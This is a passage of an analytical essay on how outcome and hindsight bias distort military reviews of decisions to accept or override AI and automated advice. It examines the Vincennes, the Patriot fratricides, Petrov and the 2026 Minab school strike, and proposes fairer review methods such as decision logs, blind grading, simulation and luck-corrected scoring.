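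If nobody asks why the operations officer sent the reserve south, the reviewers can judge the decision by little except the result. As the Bayesian examples showed, even an unbiased reviewer should give a result more weight when the reasons are missing, and outcome bias would add to that weight. Asking may be enough to fix this, but these observations are 20 to 40 years old, and trainers may now ask more questions.

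### Do reviews improve performance?

Bliss and colleagues complained in 2011 that studies of whether the Army's reviews worked had been "few and anecdotal". Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have since provided broader evidence. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 participants, in which reviews improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, or roughly 25%. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) covered 61 studies, in which the average improvement was 0.79 standard deviations across several measures of training success.

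These effects are substantial. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person or team that holds a review will outperform a randomly chosen one that doesn't about 68% to 71% of the time. But the studies include medical and other civilian teams, and they measure whether people get better at what they practice. A staff could become faster and better coordinated through reviews and still learn the wrong lesson from one unlucky override.

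Neither the meta-analyses nor the study at Fort Polk measured outcome bias. To measure it, researchers would have to give different reviewers the same exercise up to the moment of the attack and change only the ending. The main reasons to expect the bias in military reviews are civilian experiments and Lipshitz's study, in which officers judged written cases individually. A group discussion could weaken the bias if a participant remembers how uncertain things looked, or strengthen it if the first speaker blames the override and the others agree.

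An experiment by John Hollenbeck and colleagues at Michigan State University suggests that feedback about how a team reached its decision is more useful than feedback about the result alone. *Incorporating Feedback into the Military Decision Making Process to Improve Decision Making* (Smith, 1998) describes the experiment, a computer simulation in which each team's leader made the final decision after hearing from members with different expertise. Teams that received feedback on their process as well as their results decided more accurately than those that learned only their results.

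Process feedback helped mainly by teaching leaders how much weight to give each member's judgment, which they did not learn from experience alone. An AI aid is not a colleague, but an officer who uses one must also decide how far to trust its advice relative to other people's. Smith, an Army major, used the experiment to argue for a short review as soon as a staff has written its orders, before any result exists.

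In an earlier Swedish experiment that Smith summarizes, Brehmer and Hagafors had people make decisions based on the judgments of several experts. When one expert was less accurate than the others, participants noticed and relied on that expert a little less, but not by enough. A staff might make the same mistake with an aid that performs poorly in one kind of terrain. A review that covers only whether the last recommendation was right gives the staff little help in correcting this mistake.

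### Why a lucky acceptance seldom comes up

If the operations officer had accepted the aid's advice and the attack had come in the north, the crossing would have held and the reviewers would have no failure to explain. If they discussed the decision at all, they would probably call it a strength to sustain.

The U.S. Army intends every review to cover successes so that units know what they do well, and it reminds commanders to give failures as much attention as successes in their written reports. In practice, Salter and Klein note, many reviews put the most emphasis on things to improve. The Army does have one advantage over the businesses that copied its method. Its units schedule reviews in advance, so the participants will at least meet after a lucky success, whereas a company typically holds a retrospective after a failure or a stressful project.

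Reviewing only failures can waste much of a good staff's time. Suppose a staff makes 1,000 decisions like the placement of the reserve, of which 900 are sound and succeed 65% of the time, while 100 are unsound and succeed 35% of the time. A review of the failures will cover 315 sound decisions and 65 unsound ones. About 83% of the decisions reviewed will have been sound, and the review will miss the 35 unsound decisions that succeeded.

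Some evidence suggests that soldiers learn more when they review their successes as well as their failures. Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, studied two companies of Israeli soldiers doing navigation exercises. After each day's training, one company reviewed only its failures and the other reviewed both failures and successes. The second company improved more. At the start, soldiers in both companies explained their failures in more detail than their successes, and reviewing successes enriched the second company's thinking about them.

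There were only two companies, so some other difference between them could have contributed to the improvement. Navigation is also easier to learn from than the placement of a reserve. A soldier who misreads a map will usually miss the checkpoint, and one who reaches it by luck can retrace the route and find the error. If the staff accepted the AI's advice and got lucky, they would have to go back to the radio reports to notice that the reports had pointed south. Discussing the success helps only if someone asks what the staff knew before the attack.

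An officer who accepted AI advice when the reports pointed the other way has little reason to say so after a good result, because it would mean admitting that the decision was questionable. Other staff members may have seen the reports, but raising them would embarrass a colleague and perhaps a superior. The commander, who shares the credit, also has little to gain. This is inferred from the incentives rather than observed in reviews, but it would make lucky acceptances hard to find even for a facilitator who wanted to discuss them.

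Fear of error may be stronger because commanders use the reviews' findings to help judge a unit's performance. They also send written after-action reports to the next higher commander. In its January 2026 account, the U.S. Army calls the review a primary tool for evaluating training and says commanders take the findings into meetings about whether the unit has become proficient enough. These assessments are of units, but an operations officer can expect superiors to connect the staff's performance with the person who ran it.

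Participants are therefore told that the discussion is not a critique, but they know that their commander will use it to assess the unit. Some will speak freely anyway, particularly under a leader who admits mistakes first. The Army's procedure makes some allowance for reticence by having the facilitator leave at the end so that the unit can continue the discussion in private. A staff might then admit that accepting the AI's advice worked out only by luck, but the facilitator would not hear it, and the lesson might never reach the written report. Participants have even more at stake in formal investigations after real harm.

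### Software in the review

Armies are starting to collect much more data for reviews, though not necessarily the data they need to judge reliance on AI. At a 2026 exercise, an Army Reserve team tracked how much people used their digital tools and how quickly they responded, according to the U.S. Army's *Data Analysis for Decision Advantage*. Usage counts don't show whether a staff that opens its planning aid a hundred times a day is following its advice or rejecting all of it.

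The timing of reviews may change too. In Modern War Institute's *Updating the After Action Review*, a trainer from one of the Army's combat training centers asks whether units have to wait until after the action to hold a review. A discussion during an exercise, before the attack, could record the operations officer's estimate before anyone knows the result. The exercise might suffer if the discussion prompted the officer to reconsider, but a training team could accept that more easily than a staff at war.

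Other software analyzes the exercise itself. In December 2026, the Swedish defense company Saab showed a system called A3R, which uses AI to analyze large amounts of exercise data and produce insights for reviews. Halldale's *AI Turns Exercise Data Into After-Action Insights* reports that armed forces are already testing it. Saab says the system supports human evaluators without replacing them and makes training easier to compare across exercises.

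Such a system could either reinforce grading by results or help correct it. If it searches for what preceded the heaviest losses, it will flag the sound override that failed and miss the acceptance that succeeded by luck, much as a hurried trainer would. But it could also list every occasion on which the staff and the aid disagreed, regardless of the outcome, which a trainer taking notes could hardly do for a whole division. Halldale mentions no test of whether A3R's insights about a decision change with the result.

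The software would also need a record of the officer's reasons. Without one, an AI could draft a confident review in which the officer appears to have rejected a correct forecast for no reason, and the staff would have to notice that the reasons were missing.

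## Investigations of real operations: four cases

Formal investigations usually begin after real harm, and they can end careers. Four operations show how reviewers have judged people who believed or disbelieved a machine. The three older cases involved conventional software that interpreted radar or satellite signals, so they are only analogies for AI advice. The fourth, the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, involved a targeting system that uses AI.

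### The Vincennes and the airliner

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had taken the Airbus for an attacking F-14 fighter. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared what crew members reported with the data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system:

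| Shortly before the ship fired | What crew members reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 7,800 feet and descending | More than 12,000 feet and climbing |
| Speed | About 450 knots | About 380 knots |
| Identification signal | A military code associated with Iranian F-14s | A civilian code |

The captain, Will Rogers, acted on spoken reports that contradicted the ship's own data. Aegis had not advised anyone to fire, so he neither accepted nor overrode a recommendation. The inquiry concluded that the equipment had worked as designed. It attributed the false reports mainly to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", meaning that crew members who expected an attack unconsciously distorted the data to fit that expectation.

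Accounts differ on how clearly the system displayed the correct data. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the inquiry but noted that the large screens did not show altitude. Crew members had to read it from a small panel and compare successive numbers to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. An operator had left the identification equipment pointed at Bandar Abbas, where the airliner had taken off, so the military code may have come from another aircraft on the ground there. Kristen Dotterway's 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School examined the possibility that someone had looked up an outdated track number. The system had changed the airliner's number during the flight and given the old one to a different aircraft, so looking up the old number would have produced correct data about the wrong plane.

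Evidence that the aircraft was harmless was available at the time. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft, saw that it was climbing and judged it harmless. The Vincennes also carried an airline timetable, but the crew member who checked it missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. Rogers had less than four minutes to decide, during a gun battle. Someone who reads the recorded track today sees a single aircraft climbing steadily and already knows that it was an airliner.

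The inquiry found that Rogers had acted reasonably on the reports he received. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew a letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defense, and Rogers later received a medal for his time in command. The verdict showed no sign of outcome bias among the Navy's reviewers. They may have excused the decision because it was defensible, or because they sympathized with a fellow officer.

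Judging the decision separately from its result supports part of their verdict. A captain who hears that a fighter is diving towards his ship has strong grounds to fire. But the correct altitude was on a console in the same room. The hardest question about his decision is whether he had time to ask for a second reading, and it would be just as hard if the aircraft had been an F-14.

Fourteen months earlier, the frigate USS Stark had failed to defend itself against an Iraqi jet, whose missiles killed 37 sailors. The Navy removed the Stark's captain. The inquiry into the Stark found failures of readiness, so the comparison is imperfect. But an officer who knew only how the two cases ended might conclude that holding fire was riskier for a career than shooting at the wrong aircraft.

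### Patriot crews who believed the classification

Patriot is an American air-defense system that classifies radar tracks partly by how they move. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews twice shot down friendly aircraft that the system had classified as enemy missiles.

On March 23, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radar missile. The battery's equipment sent the aircraft an identification request and received no reply. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the crew had about a minute to decide and no working link to the headquarters that could have told them more. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

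The summary also criticized the system's rules for recognizing such missiles as too broad. It concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track once the Tornado changed course. It is fair to criticize the training for this, but harder to blame the crew, because a real missile would have hit them while they waited and nobody had told them how often the classification was wrong.

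On April 2, another battery shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 that Patriot had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot, Nathan White. According to John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, crews had responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping their launchers on standby. When the false missile appeared, he says, a battalion officer ordered the launchers made ready, and the system, still in automatic mode, fired. The standby precaution had not corrected the misclassification problem or taken the system out of automatic mode.

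The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties. That is more than 4,500 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Suppose, for illustration, that the software recognizes every real missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for one. It would then report 9 real missiles and about 4 false ones, so about 31% of its missile warnings would be wrong:

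4.1 / (4.1 + 9) = 0.31

Firing might be the right choice when hesitating could let an attack kill everyone at its target. A crew could make sound choices throughout the war and still kill a friendly pilot. The remedy would be better information or more time for the crew, and punishing people for a bad result would provide neither. The board mostly took this view and recommended better identification of friendly aircraft, better links between units and less reliance on automatic operation.

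### Petrov and the five missiles

Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning center near Moscow when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and soon afterward four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He was right. The satellites' sensors had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

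The Soviet Union never published an inquiry, so the story depends mainly on Petrov and on Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who made it public in the 1990s. Petrov said in interviews that he doubted the alarm because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. The last reason was weak at the time, because missiles from America would not yet have been within the radars' range.

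Petrov also said he had thought the odds of a false alarm were about even. If hindsight had distorted his memory, as it did participants' memories in Fischhoff and Beyth's study of President Nixon's trips, he would probably have remembered being surer that the alarm was false. His estimate is therefore believable, even though he gave it years after the event.

At even odds, an officer who cared only about being right might as well have tossed a coin, so the override has to be judged by the stakes. Let *p* be the chance of a real attack, *L* the harm from losing some warning time if the attack was real, and *W* the expected harm from confirming a false alarm. Calling the alarm false was the better choice if:

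*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *W*

When *p* is 50%, this reduces to *L* < *W*. Ground radars would have detected real missiles a few minutes later, which limited *L*. A confirmed alarm would not have launched anything by itself, which limited *W*, but Soviet leaders would have had very little time to discover the mistake before deciding whether to retaliate. Most people would put *W* far above *L*. If so, the override was sound even if Petrov was only 50% sure that the alarm was false, and it would have been just as sound if the missiles had been real. The lieutenant who dismissed the Opana radar report in 1941 made the same kind of choice and turned out to be wrong.

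Petrov said that a superior first praised him and then reprimanded him for leaving the log blank. He replied that he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. He believed that rewarding him would have embarrassed the people responsible for the faulty system.

The reprimand for not keeping a log seems petty given what he may have prevented, but the log would have been the best evidence of whether he had reasons or was guessing. A reviewer trying to judge the decision rather than its result would also have needed it. It is unclear whether anyone could have kept a log during those minutes.

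### The school at Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base, in a building that had once been part of the base.

Estimates of the number killed range from 156 to 182. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. A local prosecutor lowered the official Iranian figure from 168 to 156, including a six-month-old fetus. The highest total comes from Iranian state media, which reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The lower figures are better supported because they rest on lists of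 individual victims.

The military's records still listed the building as part of the base. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied data labeling it a military target, and that officers at Central Command, which ran the war, had used the data to create coordinates for the strike. But satellite images showed that by 2016 a fence separated the building from the base. They also showed that the nearby watchtowers had gone, that the building had three public entrances, and that a sports field was painted on the asphalt.

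In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), 25 senators cited press reports that an analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database entry. The Decoder reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

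CNN's sources said the other, more general warning appeared in both the old database and its replacement, and told users to update information about Iranian targets before using it. 袁 (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, summarized the CNN report for China's state news agency. Under pressure to supply targets quickly, staff first updated the ones that most threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. When the war began, they had not updated many lower-priority targets, including the one at Minab. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway, which two of Cohen's sources attributed to "expediency".

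### What remains unresolved about the AI

Early reports mostly cleared the software. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Newser summarized a Semafor report that blamed human mistakes throughout the targeting process. In October, Bloomberg reported a larger role for the software. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) recounts Bloomberg's findings, which came from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said the Maven Smart System had recommended the site for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to list proposed targets from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this omission to staff cuts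 and decisions about the team's role.

These reports can be reconciled if people left the wrong label in the records and Maven passed it on as a recommendation. But judging how officers relied on Maven requires facts that the published accounts do not establish: whether it displayed the age of the data, who approved this target, and whether that person had doubts. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision, but even if so, that person may have spent only a few seconds on it.

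The charge of overreliance therefore needs more support. If the approving officer saw a warning about old data and accepted the recommendation without checking, the officer relied on Maven too much. If Maven did not display the warning and the officer had good reason to think someone had verified the target, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the process. An officer who copied coordinates from an official database would have made the same mistake without any AI. The anonymous sources also know how the strike ended, and some may want to shift the blame to the software, another agency or their superiors.

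The investigation could settle some of this. A general from outside Central Command wrote the report and submitted it in April. One official told Cohen that it needed further work because the failures went back years. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections. EconoTimes reported that the Pentagon had announced no release date as of October 23.

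Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which is a judgment about the process. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

### Judging Minab without the result

The strike came shortly after 11 a.m. on a school day. Teachers had just announced that the school was closing, and parents were on their way to collect their children. According to Airwars, many of the bereaved parents told reporters that the strike came half an hour or less after the first notice. If the missiles had hit that evening, the building would probably have been empty. The commanders would have approved the same target on the same records, but few people outside Minab would have heard about the strike.

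If the press reports are right, the decision deserves the same criticism whether or not anyone died. The imagery was old, both databases carried warnings that the information needed updating, the military had weeks to prepare, and a recent image would have shown a school. The deaths make the failure far more terrible, and they may properly affect punishment and compensation.

A fair reviewer also has to resist hindsight, because a single warning is much easier to notice after the strike than it was on a list of targets. Suppose that 600 of the roughly 1,000 targets from the first 24 hours carried the warning about old data, and that 6 of those 600 had become schools, clinics or homes. An officer looking at any one of them would rightly have thought it 99% likely to be a valid target. The warning meant only that the data was old, so a reviewer who reads it as identifying a school is adding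 knowledge that came later.

However, by the same figures, striking all 600 would hit about six civilian sites. That was foreseeable even if nobody could tell which six. The earlier targeting example counted a successful strike as a gain of 1 and a strike that hit civilians as a loss of 20. On that scale, the 1% risk is an expected loss of 0.2 per target, so a check is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than a fifth of the gain from a successful strike. A loss of 20 is surely too low for a building with more than a hundred children in it, which strengthens the case for checking.

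Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on how long the strike can wait. Missile launchers may drive away or fire, while buildings stay where they are, so the staff had good reason to update the launcher targets first. Commanders could reply that the sailors at the base would have left once the war began, so waiting would have meant missing them. That might justify hitting parts of the base on the first day, but it would hardly justify hitting a separate building that nobody had confirmed still belonged to it.

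The 2019 note was a much stronger clue than a general warning about old data because it concerned this particular building. But if it never left the unconnected tool, the officers who approved the strike could not have weighed it. The fault would then lie with the people who let important remarks collect where no targeteer would see them, or with the reviewers who later revalidated the site. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Tim Kaine rightly asked how analysts formally report doubts about a target and what happens after they do (Kaine, 2026).

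A reviewer should also find out how often similar notes proved right, as with the caveats in an AI's output. If analysts had marked thousands of buildings and were nearly always wrong, overlooking this note would be easier to understand, though checking it with a new image would still have taken little effort.

### Harm decides which decisions get examined

Investigators examined the records for Minab because children died there. In the illustration, staff approved 600 targets using old data, and six of the strikes hit civilian sites. If only harm triggers an inquiry, investigators will read at most six files, although the other 594 approvals had the same flaw. The staff who made those approvals may even receive credit for working quickly.

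Investigators also cannot tell from the six files how dangerous the flaw is. Suppose instead that staff used old data for only 60 targets, and six of those were civilian sites. Investigators would find the same mistake in the same number of files, but old data would lead to a civilian site 10% of the time instead of 1%. To tell these situations apart, they would also have to count the strikes that used old data and went well.

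Outside researchers can document individual disasters in AI-assisted targeting, but they cannot count how often officers approved a flawed recommendation without causing harm, or prevented harm by overriding one. Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn* that the number of strikes Maven's algorithms assisted in Iraq and Syria remains classified.

Even harm does not always lead to a thorough inquiry. During the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people watching the video had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, said that he and two friends were farm workers on their way home. His friends died and he lost an arm. Shabibi reports that the military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If the vehicle was civilian, the military may still have the decision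 to act on Maven's detection wrongly recorded as a success.

Analysts completed the two basic stages of damage assessment within a week of the Minab strike. The third stage, a full review of the satellite imagery and other intelligence, usually follows a notable strike, but three sources told Cohen that it had not begun by early July. Another official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it. Central Command also restricted access to the interviews from that investigation, so officers still choosing targets in the same war could not learn from them.

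The older cases also drew attention because of their outcomes. The Patriot inquiries concentrated on the aircraft the crews shot down. Crews may have trusted the classification just as readily in the nine engagements with real missiles, but nobody had a reason to ask whether they checked it. Petrov's override became famous because it may have prevented a nuclear war. Operators who dismissed less dramatic false alarms, whether on equally good grounds or on a hunch, received no such attention.

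Counting disasters is also a poor way to test a reform. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. If one strike in 13,000 hits a full school, there is a 68% chance that the next 5,000 strikes will hit none, even if the new checks achieve nothing. Commanders would learn more from counting how many outdated records the checks catch before anyone fires.

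## Ways to grade the decision instead of the result

Someone who reviews a failed operation has to work out what people believed before it, usually from memories and from files written for other purposes. Several remedies for outcome bias and hindsight bias therefore involve recording the officer's thinking before the result is known, or hiding the result from the reviewer. Another approach is to use simulation to estimate how a choice would have turned out on average.

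### Writing the judgment down first

A decision log records an officer's judgment before the result can distort anyone's memory of it. When the decision is whether to follow an AI's advice, the log should contain the officer's first judgment before seeing the advice, then the advice itself, the software version, the officer's final choice, the reasons for it and a probability. An entry such as "Reserve south, 35% chance of a northern attack, two fresh radio reports that the AI lacks" takes a minute to write and gives a reviewer most of what they need.

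The evidence for logs is mostly indirect. People misremember their own forecasts once they know the result, and a written log preserves the original number. The mock jurors were more lenient toward a radiologist who read the scan twice, and they may also have valued the early, independent reading.

An officer who knows that reviewers will read the log has a reason to exaggerate. Someone who is 65% sure of a southern attack might write 90% to make the override look safer. Forecasting researchers discourage this with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For an officer who really believes 65%, the expected scores are:

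- Writing 65%: 0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35 × 0.65² = 0.23
- Writing 90%: 0.65 × 0.10² + 0.35 × 0.90² = 0.29

An officer gets the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe, whatever that is. The score of a single forecast depends mostly on luck, so the incentive works only if the commander averages scores over many forecasts, and an officer may take months to make enough forecasts.

A Patriot crew with one minute to decide has no time to write a log, but it could record its policy beforehand, such as how many independent signs of a missile it requires before firing. A log can also hurt an honest officer. If the officer logs a 35% chance of a northern attack and the attack comes, a hostile reviewer may treat that figure as an admission that the officer saw the danger and went ahead anyway.

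### Independent answers from the officer and the AI

Asking for the officer's judgment before showing the advice may also improve decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary advice-taking with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge the same case independently. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

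The researchers simulated this procedure with ten existing datasets, which contained more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people about skin lesions, colonoscopies, fake videos, hotel reviews and other material. The procedure was more accurate than advice-taking in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled improvement was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

The gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who received correct advice that contradicted their own answer adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the second person sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. But the procedure was worse at stopping the AI's mistakes. People who received wrong advice after answering correctly rejected it 80% of the time, while the second person rejected it only 47% of the time. The procedure still produced a net gain because the AI was right in 77%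 of cases.

If a strike on civilians does 20 times as much harm as a successful strike does good, a targeting procedure that gives more right answers may still do more damage because it also lets more wrong recommendations through. A headquarters could instead treat any disagreement as a reason not to strike.

Berger and colleagues also give a formula for the procedure's accuracy when everyone's errors are independent. With officers who are right 70% of the time and an aid that is right 80% of the time, it gives:

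0.7 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 82.6%

That is slightly better than the 80% from always following the aid. With an aid that is right 85% of the time, the procedure scores 84.7% and no longer has an advantage. Two officers who read the same radio reports will also tend to make the same mistakes, so the second opinion would improve accuracy less than the formula suggests. The procedure also takes extra staff time, since between 22% and 49% of cases in these datasets needed a second person.

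The study tested accuracy, not the fairness of reviews, so it does not show that a reviewer who can see two independent answers will treat a failed override more leniently. It does suggest that a headquarters could log an independent first judgment without losing accuracy.

### Hiding the result from the reviewer

A result cannot bias a reviewer who doesn't know it. Someone outside the review panel therefore collects only the material that existed before the result and gives it to the reviewers. They grade the decision and sign their grades before they learn what happened.

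The Dutch doctors who judged the same cases with different endings give some idea of what this could achieve. A bad ending cut their approval of the good care for abdominal pain almost in half. *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) took a similar approach to investigations. Groups of doctors in England and Wales discussed a real case that ended in suicide, homicide or no incident, depending on the version.

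A medical course described in *Preclinical curriculum of prospective case-based teaching with faculty- and student-blinded approach* hides the outcome of each case from instructors as well as students, because an instructor who knows the diagnosis cannot demonstrate how a doctor reasons without it. Military trainers face the same difficulty when they run one scenario for many units. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations* warns that people who lead reviews of medical simulations are especially vulnerable to hindsight bias, because the more often they have seen a case, the harder it is to recall how it looked the first time. An exercise staff could ask someone who has never seen the scenario to grade the reserve decision.

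Reviewers can often guess a result they haven't been told. If headquarters orders reviews only after failures, an officer who opens a file on an override already knows that it failed. Including a few successes helps only a little. Suppose 100 sound overrides produce 35 failures and 65 successes, and headquarters sends reviewers all the failures and one success in ten. About 84% of the files will then be failures. To make success and failure equally likely, headquarters would have to send about 54% of the successes. This would nearly double the work but also bring some lucky successes under review.

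The emphasis in the file may also reveal the outcome. A witness who gives a statement after the crossing falls will dwell on signs of a northern attack. Removing the line that states the result is therefore not enough, and a blind review should rely on timestamped logs, messages and recordings.

Results can't always be hidden from reviewers. Nobody could have hidden the result of the Minab strike from an American officer in 2026, for example. Hiding the result also discards some useful evidence, because a failure can suggest that the deciding officer's reports were weaker than the file implies. Reviewers can recover that evidence by grading the decision once before they learn the result and again afterward. They may change the first, signed grade only if they can name a new fact about what the officer knew or could have found out. A radio operator's statement that a report never arrived would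 justify a change, but the loss of a crossing would not.

### Comparing cases and imagining other endings

If reviewers can't avoid knowing the result, they might judge more consistently by comparing cases. For example, they could read about an officer who had good reasons to override the AI but failed alongside one who had poor reasons to accept its advice but succeeded. Seeing both files together should make the difference in reasoning obvious.

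Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the Outcome Bias*, expected that evaluating two people together would reduce outcome bias, but found the opposite. Participants evaluated someone whose fair intentions led to a bad outcome, someone whose selfish intentions led to a good one, or both. Those who saw both gave outcomes more weight than those who saw only one. The same thing happened when participants recommended how to divide money between investment managers. Joint evaluation seems to draw attention to outcomes because they are easier to compare than intentions. When the researchers drew attention to intentions before revealing the outcomes, joint evaluators were better able to overcome the bias.

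These experiments were about intentions, and an officer who accepts bad advice usually means well. They still give a practical reason to compare the reasoning in two files before disclosing both results.

When reviewers see the same decision with two different endings, there is no difference in quality for them to overlook. The result affected ratings of the bypass decision less among Baron and Hershey's students, who saw both versions, than in the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, where each participant saw only one. The samples were very different, so the comparison is only suggestive. A reviewer could apply the idea to a failed override by writing down the grade they would have given it if the attack had come in the south, and then explaining any difference from the actual grade.

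Imagining a different outcome can also reduce hindsight bias. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes and colleagues (1988) gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some were told which diagnosis was supposedly correct and then estimated the probabilities they would have given without knowing. Fewer of them showed the bias if they first had to list one reason why each diagnosis might be right. For the reserve decision, a reviewer would take two minutes to give one reason why the enemy might have attacked in the south. Reviewers should stop after two or three reasons. The pooled evidence for such remedies is weak, so this exercise can supplement hiding the result but is a poor substitute for it.

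### Replaying the decision many times

A simulation can show how a choice would have turned out on average. Analysts recreate the situation at the moment of the decision, run it many times with the officer's actual choice and many times with the alternative, and compare the average results.

Suppose they replay the reserve decision 1,000 times with the reserve in the south and 1,000 times with it in the north, and each run ends with a crossing held or lost. If the chance of a northern attack is 35%, they can expect about 350 losses with the reserve in the south and 650 with it in the north, a difference of 30 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves that difference, is:

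√(0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000) = 0.021

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 26 to 34 points, so the override clearly does better in the replay. With only 100 runs of each choice, the standard error would be 6.7 points and the interval would run from about 17 to 43. Close calls need many more runs. If the chance of a northern attack is 49%, the true difference is only 2 points, and analysts would need about 5,000 runs of each choice to get the standard error down to 1 point.

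Giving both choices the same random events would double the variance of the difference between their results, because each placement of the reserve stops any attack that defeats the other. Analysts often pair runs this way so that they need fewer of them, but here they would need more.

More runs cannot correct a wrong assumption, because the replay takes the 35% as an input and does not test it. Suppose the analysts build the model after a northern attack, and hindsight leads them to set the chance of one at 51%. The override then looks 2 points worse than accepting the advice. With a million runs of each choice, the standard error is less than a tenth of a point, so the analysts would have a very precise estimate for concluding that the officer was wrong, but it would depend on a probability inflated by hindsight.

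Replay is more useful when the result depends on many steps that people can measure separately, such as how long the reserve takes to move, how often radios fail and how quickly a bridge goes up. A simulation can combine these, which nobody can do reliably in their head. It can also include the enemy's reaction when the reserve leaves. But the enemy's intentions remain a guess, so analysts should report the result for a range of guesses. In this example, they would report that the override is better if the chance of a northern attack is below 50%. The reviewers can then debate whether the evidence available that night supported a chance that low.

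### Removing luck from the score

Poker researchers have a way to separate skill from luck with less data. In 2015, a program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by a margin that players consider huge, but luck affects poker so much that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a method, the action-informed value assessment tool, that corrects the result of each hand for luck.

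After each chance event, such as a card being dealt, the method estimates how much the event changed the player's prospects. It subtracts gains from the player's final score and adds back losses. These corrections average zero over all the cards that could have been dealt, so they don't favor any player in the long run. AIVAT applies the same correction to the random choices of any player whose strategy is known and also averages over the other private cards that player could have held.

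The reserve decision shows the basic way to correct a result for luck. Each lost crossing scores 1 and each held crossing scores 0. With the reserve in the south, the expected score before the attack is 0.35. If the attack comes in the north, the score rises to 1, and the increase of 0.65 is bad luck. If it comes in the south, the score falls to 0, and the decrease of 0.35 is good luck.

| | Raw score | Correction for luck | Corrected score |
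|---|---|---|---|
| Override, northern attack | 1 | −0.65 | 0.35 |
| Override, southern attack | 0 | +0.35 | 0.35 |
| Accept, northern attack | 0 | +0.65 | 0.65 |
| Accept, southern attack | 1 | −0.35 | 0.65 |

The corrected score depends only on the officer's choice. Real corrections are imperfect because nobody knows exactly how good a position is, but Burch and colleagues prove that even poor estimates leave the average right. Suppose the analysts wrongly think that, when the reserve is in the south, a northern attack means losing 0.8 of a crossing and a southern attack 0.1. The expected loss is then 0.345, and the corrected scores are 0.545 after a northern attack and 0.245 after a southern one. Weighted by the probabilities of the two attacks, 35% and 65%, the scores still average 0.35.

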